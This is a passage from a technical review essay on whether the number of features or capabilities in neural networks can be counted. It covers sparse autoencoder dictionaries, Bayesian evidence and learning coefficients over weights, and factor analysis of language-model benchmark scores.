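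*Priors in Time* proves a related result for sparse autoencoders in general: even neighbouring points on a curved surface can activate different sets of dictionary entries. The number of entries then measures how finely the dictionary divides the surface. We could still use description length to choose the best number of entries for a given error, but 19 would not be the number of features in any ordinary sense.

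### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case that a true number of features exists, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds every activation vector from a fixed set of M directions, the atoms, using at most K at a time. They also assume that no small set of atoms nearly cancels out, which guarantees that the active atoms can be recovered from the vector.

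If the inputs are varied enough to cover every combination of K atoms, this description is essentially unique. Peng and colleagues prove that no exact dictionary can use fewer than K entries per input, and that any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K. M would therefore be a well-defined property of the network, not a setting the researcher chooses.

A second theorem covers dictionaries with fewer entries than there are atoms. If a dictionary of m entries comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, it recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms after the m most common ones. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover the common atoms that smaller ones find, and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th atom is proportional to 1/i², quadrupling the dictionary's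 size only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to find. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts:

- About 70 per cent of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary.
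- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal components, the median was 1 per cent and the maximum 15.
- Large dictionaries recovered both broad and narrow features. On three hierarchies, including places and biological species, accuracy at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 entries.

Some broad entries disappeared and came back. With 512 entries, one entry detected 96 per cent of the examples beginning with "ab" and most others beginning with "a". With 2,048 entries, the broad entry detected only 24 per cent of the "ab" examples, because a new entry combined "a" and "ab". With 131,072 entries, a broad entry again detected most of the "ab" examples (95 per cent), and there was also a separate entry for "ab".

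This is good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only produce ever finer pieces, but the first test is less strict than it sounds. Two directions matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. An entry that mixes two perpendicular atoms equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it could match either. The broad entry's return also depended on the number of active entries, which Peng and colleagues had set at 32 for the small dictionaries and 128 for the largest. When they allowed the small dictionaries as many active entries as the large ones, the broad entry no longer disappeared.

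That result partly reconciles the theory with Dorrell's. His objective penalises total activation, so merging two active entries always lowers the loss if there is room for another entry. Peng and colleagues instead fix the number of active entries, which removes this incentive if that number is large enough. Both attribute splitting to the autoencoder's training. They disagree about what would remain in a very large dictionary, which depends on the objective.

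Peng and colleagues also address the problem of curved features. If atoms tend to be active in overlapping groups, their sums can trace a curve. In the paper's data, small sets of entries reproduced the curved arrangements of dates and colours. A circle could therefore consist of several atoms. This shows that curves are compatible with the theory, but a network that stored a continuous angle could produce the same activations, and it is not obvious that any further data would distinguish the two.

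Of the 131,072 features in each embedding model's dictionary, the two models shared about 11,000 whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. These shared features are unlikely to be accidents of training, though they could reflect the texts more than the models. They include topics such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetches, a genus of plants. Recognising a topic is at most a small part of a capability, so even a correct value of M would be far from a count of capabilities.

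The experiments do not estimate M. In principle, the reconstruction error should reach zero once the dictionary contains every atom, but Peng and colleagues expect M to be very large, and real activations may never fit exactly. They also have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of a language model that generates text.

### How large dictionaries have become

In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, near the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues interpret these entries as mixtures of an atom for the region with atoms for each place, and predict that they would separate if more entries could be active at once. In their own dictionaries, the typical cosine between entries for different prefixes beginning with "a" fell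 from 0.144 to 0.008 when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 entries, although the number of active entries also doubled.

The "millions" of features in He and colleagues' work are a total over many dictionaries, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 entries. The smallest of their three Qwen3 models has 28 layers, and dictionaries of the larger size at three places in every layer add up to about 5.5 million entries. Many of these are probably duplicates, because much of the information in one layer is carried over to the next. For the outputs of attention blocks, which move information between tokens, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than the smaller ones.

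Hatua and colleagues judged dictionary size by its effect on behaviour. They trained four language models on facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the dictionary entries most specific to one author and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text about that author compared with the others. A ratio of 1 means that the damage was equal:

| Dictionary entries | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
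|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

GPT-2 Small did best with the smallest dictionary, and the other three models did best with the largest. The best size depends on the model, but the results do not identify it for any of them, because every optimum lies at one end of the range tested.

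## Can the evidence be computed over the network's weights instead?

The methods so far fit a separate statistical model to the activation vectors. But a neural network is already a statistical model. It assigns probabilities to labels or to the next token, its weights are the parameters, and its training examples are the data. With a prior over the weights, the network has its own evidence, which requires no assumptions about how the activations were generated.

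Evidence computed over the weights penalises constrained directions in weight space, not dimensions of the representation. A linear network with 100 inputs, one hidden unit and 100 outputs has a one-dimensional hidden layer but 200 weights. Doubling the weights into the hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves every output unchanged, so the data can constrain 199 directions in weight space.

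### The effective number of parameters

MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* includes a way to count constrained directions. Near the best-fitting weights, treat the log-likelihood as quadratic and choose axes along which it curves independently. Let h be the curvature along one axis, and give the weights a Gaussian prior with precision a, which is one over its variance. The prior variance is then 1/a and the posterior variance is 1/(h + a). The data remove this share of the prior variance:

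1 − a/(h + a) = h/(h + a)

The share is close to one for a direction that the data determine and close to zero for one they leave alone. Its sum over all directions is the effective number of parameters. For four directions and a = 1:

| Curvature h | Effective parameters, h/(h + 1) | Penalty in the log evidence, ½ log(1 + h) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
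| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Total | 2.41 | 3.86 |

The model has four weights, but the data determine about 2.4 of them. The penalty in the last column is minus the log of the Occam factor.

Wesley Maddox, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson revived the measure for deep networks in 2020, arguing that a network with many parameters can still be simple. But the measure depends on the prior and the sample size. Lowering *a* to 0.01 raises the total in the example from 2.4 to 3.5. With *a* unchanged, ten times as much data multiplies every curvature by ten and raises the total from 2.4 to 3.0.

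### The evidence scores a prior

The evidence averages a network's performance over the prior, but someone choosing between trained networks usually wants to know how well each will predict new data. Lotfi and colleagues show that these two criteria can lead to different choices.

They consider the evidence well suited to comparing fixed theories. General relativity could explain very few orbits of Mercury other than the one astronomers observed, while an undiscovered planet could have explained many, so the observed orbit favours relativity. Nobody fits relativity to the orbit and then asks how good the fitted theory is, but people use neural networks after fitting them to data.

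In one experiment, they generated 100 observations from a sum of nine pairs of sine and cosine waves, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. They compared a model with nine pairs to one with three, using a standard normal prior for every coefficient. The log evidence was 28.9 for nine pairs and 53.8 for three, so the odds favoured the wrong number by about 65 billion to one. Yet after 50 observations, the model with nine pairs already predicted the next one better. The evidence favoured three pairs until there were 297 observations.

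The first few predictions caused the disagreement. The true coefficients of the d-th pair had a standard deviation of 1/d², or about 0.012 for the ninth pair, but the prior allowed values around 1. The larger model's early predictions were therefore far too spread out. When Lotfi and colleagues gave it a prior that matched the true coefficients, its evidence rose to about that of the smaller model, while its fitted curve barely changed. A poor prior can thus make the evidence favor three components when there are nine.

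Tuning the prior to raise the evidence creates the opposite risk. Lotfi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 50 points, with a small neural network as its mean function. Maximising the evidence made the network follow the points closely, and the model made confident, wrong predictions elsewhere. The Occam factor could not prevent this because it does not depend on the mean function.

If a prior is fixed in advance, high evidence can guarantee good average predictions under certain conditions. Comparing k priors weakens the guarantee by adding log k to a penalty, but this adds only 3.9 nats for fifty priors. Tuning a prior continuously means comparing infinitely many, so the guarantee no longer holds.

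These problems don't rule out using the evidence to count dimensions in a simple model. Lotfi and colleagues cite Minka's method for choosing the number of PCA dimensions as a clear success. Their objection matters most for deep networks, where nobody knows a sensible prior for millions of weights and the sample is far too small for the large-sample guarantee to help.

### One peak among many

Researchers also have to approximate the evidence of a deep network, usually with the Laplace approximation, which fits a single Gaussian to one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues show how this can fail, using a model with one parameter, w. The data are normally distributed around sin(w), and w has a uniform prior between −α and α. Because the sine repeats, the posterior has many peaks. Making α ten times as large gives about ten times as many peaks, each with a tenth of the prior density,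 so the true evidence barely changes. The Laplace approximation includes only one peak, so its estimate falls tenfold.

Neural networks have many equivalent peaks. Reordering 100 hidden units, along with their weights, gives the same function, and there are 100! possible orders. A one-peak approximation can therefore underestimate the log evidence by ln(100!), or about 364 nats, for this reason alone. That error is easy to correct, and it matters less when comparing networks of similar width, because going from 100 to 101 units changes it by only 4.6 nats. Peaks that correspond to different functions are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many there are.

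The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers keep only its diagonal or certain blocks. Reparametrising the same functions also changes the Laplace estimate, although the true evidence stays the same.

### Choosing between image classifiers

In 2021, Alexander Immer and colleagues made the Laplace approximation practical for larger networks. They used it to predict which architectures would generalise best and to set the prior precision during training. Later work used the evidence to learn symmetries, such as whether rotating an image should change its label.

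Lotfi and colleagues repeated the architecture comparison with 25 convolutional and residual networks on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, with the prior precision fixed at 100, networks with higher estimated evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. The correlation became increasingly negative as they lowered the precision to 0.1 and then 0.001. The precision had little effect on accuracy, so the ranking by evidence changed mainly because the penalty changed.

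Fitting a separate precision for each layer, as Immer and colleagues had done, made the correlation positive again. This supports the original result, but only for this way of fitting the prior. With a single fitted precision for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks. In 1992, MacKay had also found that separate precisions for each layer made the evidence a better guide to generalisation.

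The amount of training data also mattered. Lotfi and colleagues trained six architectures, with between 62,000 and 20 million parameters, on 250 to 45,000 images. The estimated evidence was positively correlated with the probability the networks gave to test images when the training set was small, and negatively correlated when it was large. These experiments all use the Laplace approximation, so we can't tell from them how much of the result comes from its errors and how much from the exact evidence. The experiment with sine and cosine waves used the exact evidence, so approximation is not the only problem.

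### Why the remedy for prediction does not suit counting

Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early predictions. Their conditional marginal likelihood uses the first m − 1 observations to update the prior and scores the model only on the rest:

log p(xₘ, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁, M)

The result depends on the order of the data, so they averaged over several random orders. They trained the image classifiers on 80 per cent of the training images, used 5 per cent to adjust the width of the Laplace approximation, and computed the score on the remaining 15 per cent. The score correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The largest convolutional networks were an exception because they were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

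In the wave experiment, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 85 observations and reported scores of 11.45 for three pairs and 28.9 for nine. The 28.9 is probably a misprint, because it equals the ordinary evidence for the same model, and the score for 15 or 16 observations with this much noise could be at most about 22. The conclusion doesn't depend on that number, since the model with nine pairs was better at predicting each new observation after the first 50.

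The conditional score is less useful for counting because it removes most of the penalty for an unneeded parameter. In the earlier example of an unknown mean and 100 observations, the wider predictions of the richer model reduced its evidence by a factor of about ten. If we condition on the first 80 observations, the factor is only √(101/81), or 1.12, and it stays near that level as the sample grows if we always condition on 80 per cent of the data. The conditional score is therefore a better guide to prediction, but unlike the ordinary evidence, it is not guaranteed to converge on the true count.

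### The local learning coefficient

Even with a sensible prior, redundant weights are a problem for any method based on curvature, as they were in probabilistic PCA. The learning coefficient λ again replaces half the parameter count. For a trained network, the relevant value is the local learning coefficient, which is the value of λ near the weights that training found.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks:

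V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For some networks, the formula for the volume also includes a logarithmic factor. If the loss is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, the radius of the region is proportional to √ε and its volume to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, and halving ε halves the area. With a loss of w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and halving ε reduces the area by only 16 per cent. The coefficient λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when we halve the permitted error.

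The patch size from the first section shows how these measures treat unused information. Suppose that part of a linear network has ten weights that write the size into a layer and four that read it out again. In the first two rows below, the task does not require the size. In the third, it does:

| Patch size | Directions with curvature | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither written nor read (all 14 weights zero) | 0 | 2 |
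| Written but not read | 4 | 2 |
| Written, read and needed | 13 | 6.5 |

If the network writes the size without reading it, the four reading weights must stay at zero, while the other ten can vary freely. If all 14 weights are zero, changing any one alone has no effect, so there is no curvature. But the region of low loss still shrinks as fast as if four directions were constrained. When the task needs the size, the only free change is to scale the writing weights up and the reading weights down.

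In this example, the learning coefficient rises only when the network uses the patch size, whereas a count of activation dimensions also rises when the network merely stores it. But the coefficient rises by 4.5, and this amount would change with different numbers of weights, so we can't tell from it how many quantities the network uses.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the trained weights at random and measure how much the loss rises:

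λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

The sampler draws weights with a probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss − ½γ × squared distance from the trained weights), where n is the sample size and β is 1/log n. Each step moves the weights down the loss gradient on a small batch of data, adds Gaussian noise and pulls the weights back towards their trained values with a strength set by γ.

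For a quadratic loss, we can work out the result by hand. A direction in which the average loss has curvature h contributes:

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

This is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters for that direction, with nβh as the curvature and γ as the prior precision. The methods differ when the loss is not quadratic. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ has no curvature at the minimum, so MacKay's formula gives zero, but the sampling estimate approaches ¼ when γ is small.

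Deep linear networks are the best test cases because Miki Aoyagi published their exact learning coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates matched these values in networks with up to 100 million parameters, even at weights found by ordinary training. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) also tested a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. Sampling with small batches gave almost the same estimates as a slower, standard method that uses all the data at every step. This shows that the shortcut works, but the ReLU estimates could not be checked against an exact value.

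Exact results for nonlinear networks are still rare. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on the learning coefficient for networks with smooth nonlinearities and describes general formulas as largely unknown outside special cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for computing it exactly in models with two parameters, including a small neural network with repeated weights.

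Without exact values to check against, researchers can only compare estimates with each other. Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier in several ways and found lower estimates with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. Test accuracy rose as the estimates fell, even though most of the networks had reached a training loss of zero. The estimates therefore capture a difference between the networks that the training loss doesn't.

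### From five features to six

One experiment comes close to using the evidence over weights to count stored features. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version of Elhage and colleagues' network with six features and two dimensions. Exactly one feature is active in each input. The main solutions are regular polygons, with one corner for each stored feature:

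| Solution | Features stored | Learning coefficient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 5 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The network has 18 parameters, with two weights and a bias for each of the six features. Rotating the whole polygon does not change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 constrained directions and a coefficient of 8.5. In the simple pentagon, the sixth feature's two weights and bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 constrained directions and a coefficient of 7.

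Minus the log evidence for each region of weight space is approximately:

n × loss + λ log n + a constant

The posterior concentrates where this sum is smallest. With few observations, the pentagon's lower coefficient outweighs its higher loss. As n grows, the loss matters more and the posterior shifts to the hexagon. The theory predicts this shift at about 600 observations.

Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling from the posterior with a standard normal prior, using ten data sets at each sample size. They classified each posterior sample by its polygon. The classification was unreliable below 400 observations, but the main change from pentagons to hexagons came between 600 and 700, close to the prediction. This agreement is good evidence that the theory works at realistic sample sizes, at least in a network this small.

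Chen and colleagues instead used ordinary training on 1,000 examples, starting networks near a square. The loss often stayed level while a network was near one polygon, then dropped as it moved to another, and the estimated coefficient rose. Some networks went from a square to a pentagon and then to the pentagon with a constant guess. None went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the posterior favours hexagons at this sample size. A trained network may therefore store fewer features than the evidence would select.

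We also can't convert the coefficient into a number of features, even here. The hexagon stores six features and the second pentagon stores five, but they have the same coefficient.

### Compressing language models

For language models, researchers have checked the coefficient against how far they can compress the weights. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) start from a two-part code that sends the weights at a useful precision and then the data. They prove that some code of this kind needs only about λ log n nats more than a code based on the true distribution.

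They use a less formal argument to connect this result with rounding. If we round each of d weights to a grid with spacing s, each cell of the grid has volume sᵈ. Setting this equal to the volume of the low-loss region, roughly ε^λ, gives the number of bits per weight:

log₂(1/s) ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

When ε is 1/16, an ordinary model, whose λ is d/2, needs about two bits per weight, and a model with a tenth of that λ needs about 0.2. The formula is only a rough guide, because a cell with the right volume may still stick out of a long, thin region.

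Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using a grid of allowed values. For training checkpoints, they found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Within each model, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient over a range of checkpoints they selected, and the fitted line explained at least 98 per cent of the variation.

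This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities generally rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same checkpoints would be strongly correlated. Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the limit mostly rose with the coefficient, but it levelled off late in the training of the largest model. The results from removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

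The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. The theoretically justified value of β made sampling unstable, so Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. With these settings, the formula for a quadratic loss implies that a direction contributes half its full amount if its curvature is 10 and almost nothing if its curvature is far below 10, so changing γ would change which directions count. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be systematically wrong and that varying β affects them.

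The connection with code length extends beyond neural networks. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) study an idealised predictor that combines every possible computer program, giving more weight to shorter ones. They prove that its code length for a data set is at most the code length from a given statistical model's evidence, plus a constant. This upper bound includes the learning coefficient multiplied by log n. Because it is only an upper bound, a different program might describe the same data more briefly, and the coefficient still depends on the chosen model as well as the data.

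### From constrained weights to capabilities

The same ability can have different learning coefficients, depending on how the network implements it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained networks to classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are correctly nested, and the other checks only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it would wrongly accept ")(".

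When two solutions have the same loss, the evidence is higher for the one with the lower coefficient, by a factor of roughly n to the power of the difference. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 2, the factor is about 100 million. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the coefficients of the two rules, then gave some examples more weight to make one rule less favourable. Retraining on the reweighted data changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule. This suggests that the coefficient reflects something real about how a network solves a task, but both rules would count as one capability on the original training data.

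A single capability can also involve many directions in weight space. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues, who adapted a language model with 335 million parameters to a new task. Adjusting only 200 parameters achieved 90 per cent of the performance they got from adjusting all of them. Even if the task required just one new capability, counting directions in weight space could give a number as high as 200.

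The measures could be more useful for estimating the size of a capability. Loss is always measured on some set of data, so one could estimate the coefficient on only arithmetic questions or only French text. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that future work could bound how much information is needed to transmit a particular capability. Much of a model's capacity goes into memorising its training data, so one capability may need far less information than the whole model.

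Such estimates might also show how much two capabilities overlap. If the trained weights minimise the loss on both kinds of data, and each capability depends on its own weights, the coefficient for the combined data is the sum of the coefficients for each kind. If the capabilities share a mechanism, as month and weekday arithmetic do in Llama-3.1-8B, the combined coefficient should be smaller than that sum. But someone would have to list the capabilities and choose data for each before making these estimates.

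## Do benchmark scores reveal how many capabilities there are?

Factor analysis of test scores might supply the missing list of capabilities. Psychologists have long used it to infer a few broad abilities from people's results on many tests. When it is applied to AI, the data are a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each test, rather than activation vectors. The hidden variables are capability factors, and their weights in each score are called loadings.

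### Three factors from 29 language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, on HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. They kept 27 of its 34 tasks and dropped those with too much missing data or no clear cognitive basis. Across the models, the average correlation between scores on pairs of tasks was 0.56.

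To set the number of factors, they used the Hull method, which weighs the improvement in fit from each extra factor against the added complexity. It selected three, while a plot of the eigenvalues suggested three or four. They then fitted a three-factor model by maximum likelihood:

| Factor | Typical tasks | Share of variance | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Summarising news, answering questions about a passage | 33% | 0.70 |
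| Language modelling | Predicting the next word in various texts | 31% | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems, finding patterns | 17% | 0.51 |

The three factors account for 82 per cent of the variance, but the model fits poorly by the usual standards. The CFI and TLI, which compare it with a model in which all the tests are unrelated, were 0.70 and 0.61, while researchers normally want at least 0.90. The RMSEA, which measures misfit per degree of freedom, was 0.26, and anything above 0.10 usually counts as unacceptable.

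Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit from such a small sample, which is reasonable because the indices work badly when there are almost as many tests as models. If the 27 tests were unrelated, the correct factor model would have no factors, yet its RMSEA in a sample of 29 models would still average about 0.18. The poor fit therefore doesn't refute the three factors, but a sample this small can't do much to confirm them either.

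### How the Bayesian method finds the number

As a check, Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that infers the number of factors along with the model's other parameters. The method, from *Bayesian Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Conti, Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues, 2014), assumes that each test loads on at most one factor, although the factors may be correlated. It treats a test that loads on none as pure noise.

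Each factor must also have at least three tests. Suppose three tests of the same factor have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so the loadings must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With only the first two tests, the correlation of 0.72 could come from loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 or from many other pairs. For 27 tests, this rule allows at most nine factors.

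The computation is a random walk through possible assignments of tests to factors:

1. Start with some assignment.
2. Reassign the tests one by one, with probabilities that depend on how well each factor explains each test. Then redraw the loadings, the noise and the factors themselves. Repeat this several times, temporarily allowing factors with only one or two tests.
3. Accept the result if every factor in use has at least three tests. Otherwise return to the previous assignment.
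4. Repeat tens of thousands of times. The share of steps spent at each number of factors estimates that number's posterior probability.

The probabilities in step 2 average over the loadings and the noise variances, so they penalize unneeded factors, as Minka's method for PCA does.

The prior can still affect the count. If it allows almost perfect correlations between factors, one real factor can split into several near-copies. Conti and colleagues ran into this problem with 131 measurements of British ten-year-olds, tightened the prior to prevent it, and ended up with 13 factors.

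In simulations, the method did far better than the usual criteria. With 120 tests, 12 true factors and 500 observations, it found the right number of factors in 98 per cent of runs. BIC most often gave 7, and Kaiser's rule, which keeps every eigenvalue above 1, most often gave 26. But each simulated test loaded on at most one factor, as the method assumes, and every data set had at least 500 observations.

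For the language models, three factors had the highest posterior probability. The method assigned nine tasks to reasoning, thirteen to comprehension and four to language modelling, and left out a test based on law-school admission questions. This agrees well with the maximum-likelihood analysis, but both analyses used the same 29 models, so any peculiarity of that sample would affect both. The restriction to one factor per test is also doubtful for benchmarks, since MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, had loadings of 0.64 on reasoning and 0.45 on comprehension in the maximum-likelihood analysis.

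### Eight, five or one

Later studies used different models, tests and rules, and arrived at different counts. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested models from 24 families on a wide range of tasks. Kearns used a public leaderboard of open models and the parts of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed its own collection of recent results in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

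| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, then Bayesian factor analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | Parallel analysis | 1, and a borderline second |

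Kaiser's rule is a weak basis for a count. It keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is above 1, the variance of a single standardised test, but in a small sample chance alone produces many such eigenvalues. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tests, about 18 eigenvalues would be above 1. The problem is less severe when real factors explain most of the variance, as they seem to in Maimon and colleagues' data, but it still makes the weaker factors suspect. Their sixth factor, labelled social and ethical judgement, has no loading larger than 0.38, so it accounts for at most 14 per cent of the variance in any test.

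Maimon and colleagues tested how stable their eight-factor solution was. With six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight changed only moderately. All eight also reappeared when they left out a random 30 per cent of the models. They present eight as a useful level of detail for these tests and do not claim it is the one correct number.

Parallel analysis replaces Kaiser's fixed threshold with one that depends on the size of the table:

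1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the tests' correlation matrix and list them from largest to smallest.
2. Generate many tables of unrelated random scores, with the same numbers of models and tests, and calculate their eigenvalues too.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, then the second with the second, and so on. Keep factors until a real eigenvalue no longer exceeds the random ones.

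Zhao, Gao and colleagues used a strict version in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026). It requires each real eigenvalue to exceed 95 per cent of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. Other versions use the average of those random eigenvalues.

The threshold falls as the number of models grows. The largest eigenvalue in random data averages about 3.5 for 29 models and 27 tests, but about 1.12 for 4,395 models and 19 tests. A large study can therefore detect weaker factors, so its count is not directly comparable with a small study's.

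Parallel analysis can also miss factors when the first is very strong. Suppose there are 20 tests and the first eigenvalue is 12. The other 19 eigenvalues average only 0.42. But the random tables have no dominant factor, so their second eigenvalue is always above 1. A second real factor is therefore counted only if its eigenvalue is more than twice the average of those 19.

In Kearns's data, parallel analysis recommended five factors. When he subtracted the part of each score that a model's parameter count predicts, a sixth factor came out just above the threshold, but he kept five. Three of the five account for 91 per cent of the shared variance in his preferred factor model, so the other two hardly matter. Kearns also calculated BIC, but only to compare factor models that each had five factors.

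Epoch AI found that one component, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks, explained about half the variance. The second component, which was only borderline, gave high scores to models that did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so it may reflect one company's priorities more than a distinct ability. Epoch AI may also have exaggerated the first component by filling in missing scores from the five most similar models, which tends to make models look more consistent across benchmarks than they are.

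*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks and found a chain of three factors, with general problem-solving influencing instruction-following, and instruction-following influencing mathematical reasoning. Six benchmarks are very few for counting capabilities, because three factors can fit almost any six-by-six correlation matrix. The result therefore depends heavily on the study's causal assumptions, including how it accounts for the base model each model was developed from.

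### An ability that every model shares

Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have to the same degree. Take four invented models and six tests:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | French | German | Grammar | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 95 |
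| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 95 | 95 |

Scores on the two arithmetic tests are positively correlated, as are scores on the two language tests, but the arithmetic scores are uncorrelated with the language scores. Factor analysis therefore finds two factors. Although these models do best at grammar and spelling, their scores on those tests don't vary, so the tests add no factors.

Adding a model E that scores 60 on the first four tests and 20 on grammar and spelling would raise the number of factors to three, even though the original four models have not changed. If the table instead contained only A, D and some models in between, arithmetic and languages would be perfectly correlated and there would be only one factor. Model A could still add and translate, perhaps by entirely separate mechanisms.

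The same thing can happen as models improve. Once every model gets nearly full marks on a group of tests, the factor behind those scores disappears from the data, even though more models now have the ability.

Epoch AI raises a similar problem about its own dominant component. One explanation, which it calls "deep", is that a single ability underlies performance on all the benchmarks. The other, which it calls "contingent", is that models have many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce nearly the same table of scores. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

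### Variation within a single model

A model's results also vary from one task or attempt to the next, and averaging its scores removes this variation. Zhao and colleagues measured the proportion that remains in a study of behavioural traits, such as how much an AI agent plans ahead. They used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

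Zhao and colleagues kept a feature of behaviour if at least 10 per cent of its variance was between models, among other conditions. At that limit, the other 90 per cent is between runs of the same model. If the variance is 1 between models and 9 within them, averaging 30 independent runs reduces the within-model part to 0.3, so the averages mostly reflect differences between models. The averages are therefore suitable for comparing models, and the study found six factors in them. But these factors describe only a small part of how any one agent's behaviour varies.

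Counts based on activations have the opposite limitation, because all their data come from variation within a single network. They could include separate latent variables for arithmetic and translation where test scores show only one factor, without either count being wrong.

### The choice of tests

A capability can form a factor only if several tests measure it. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tasks load mainly on language modelling. If they had included only one of the four, the model would have assigned most of that task's distinctive variation to error, and the factor would probably have vanished. Adding three slightly different spelling tests to a benchmark could create a spelling factor. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on which tasks they used, and that those tasks did not cover abilities such as writing poetry.

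Tests can also form a factor because they share a method of measurement. Conti and colleagues' data on children included ratings by mothers and by teachers, and the two sets loaded on different factors even where the questions were worded identically. Anxiety therefore appears twice among the 13 factors. Three of the four language-modelling tasks in Burnell and colleagues' data are scored on how well a model predicts text, while most other tasks are scored on its answers, so the language-modelling factor may partly reflect this difference in scoring. All of Kearns's tests are multiple-choice, so they could miss abilities that appear only in open-ended work.

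### Models that are not independent

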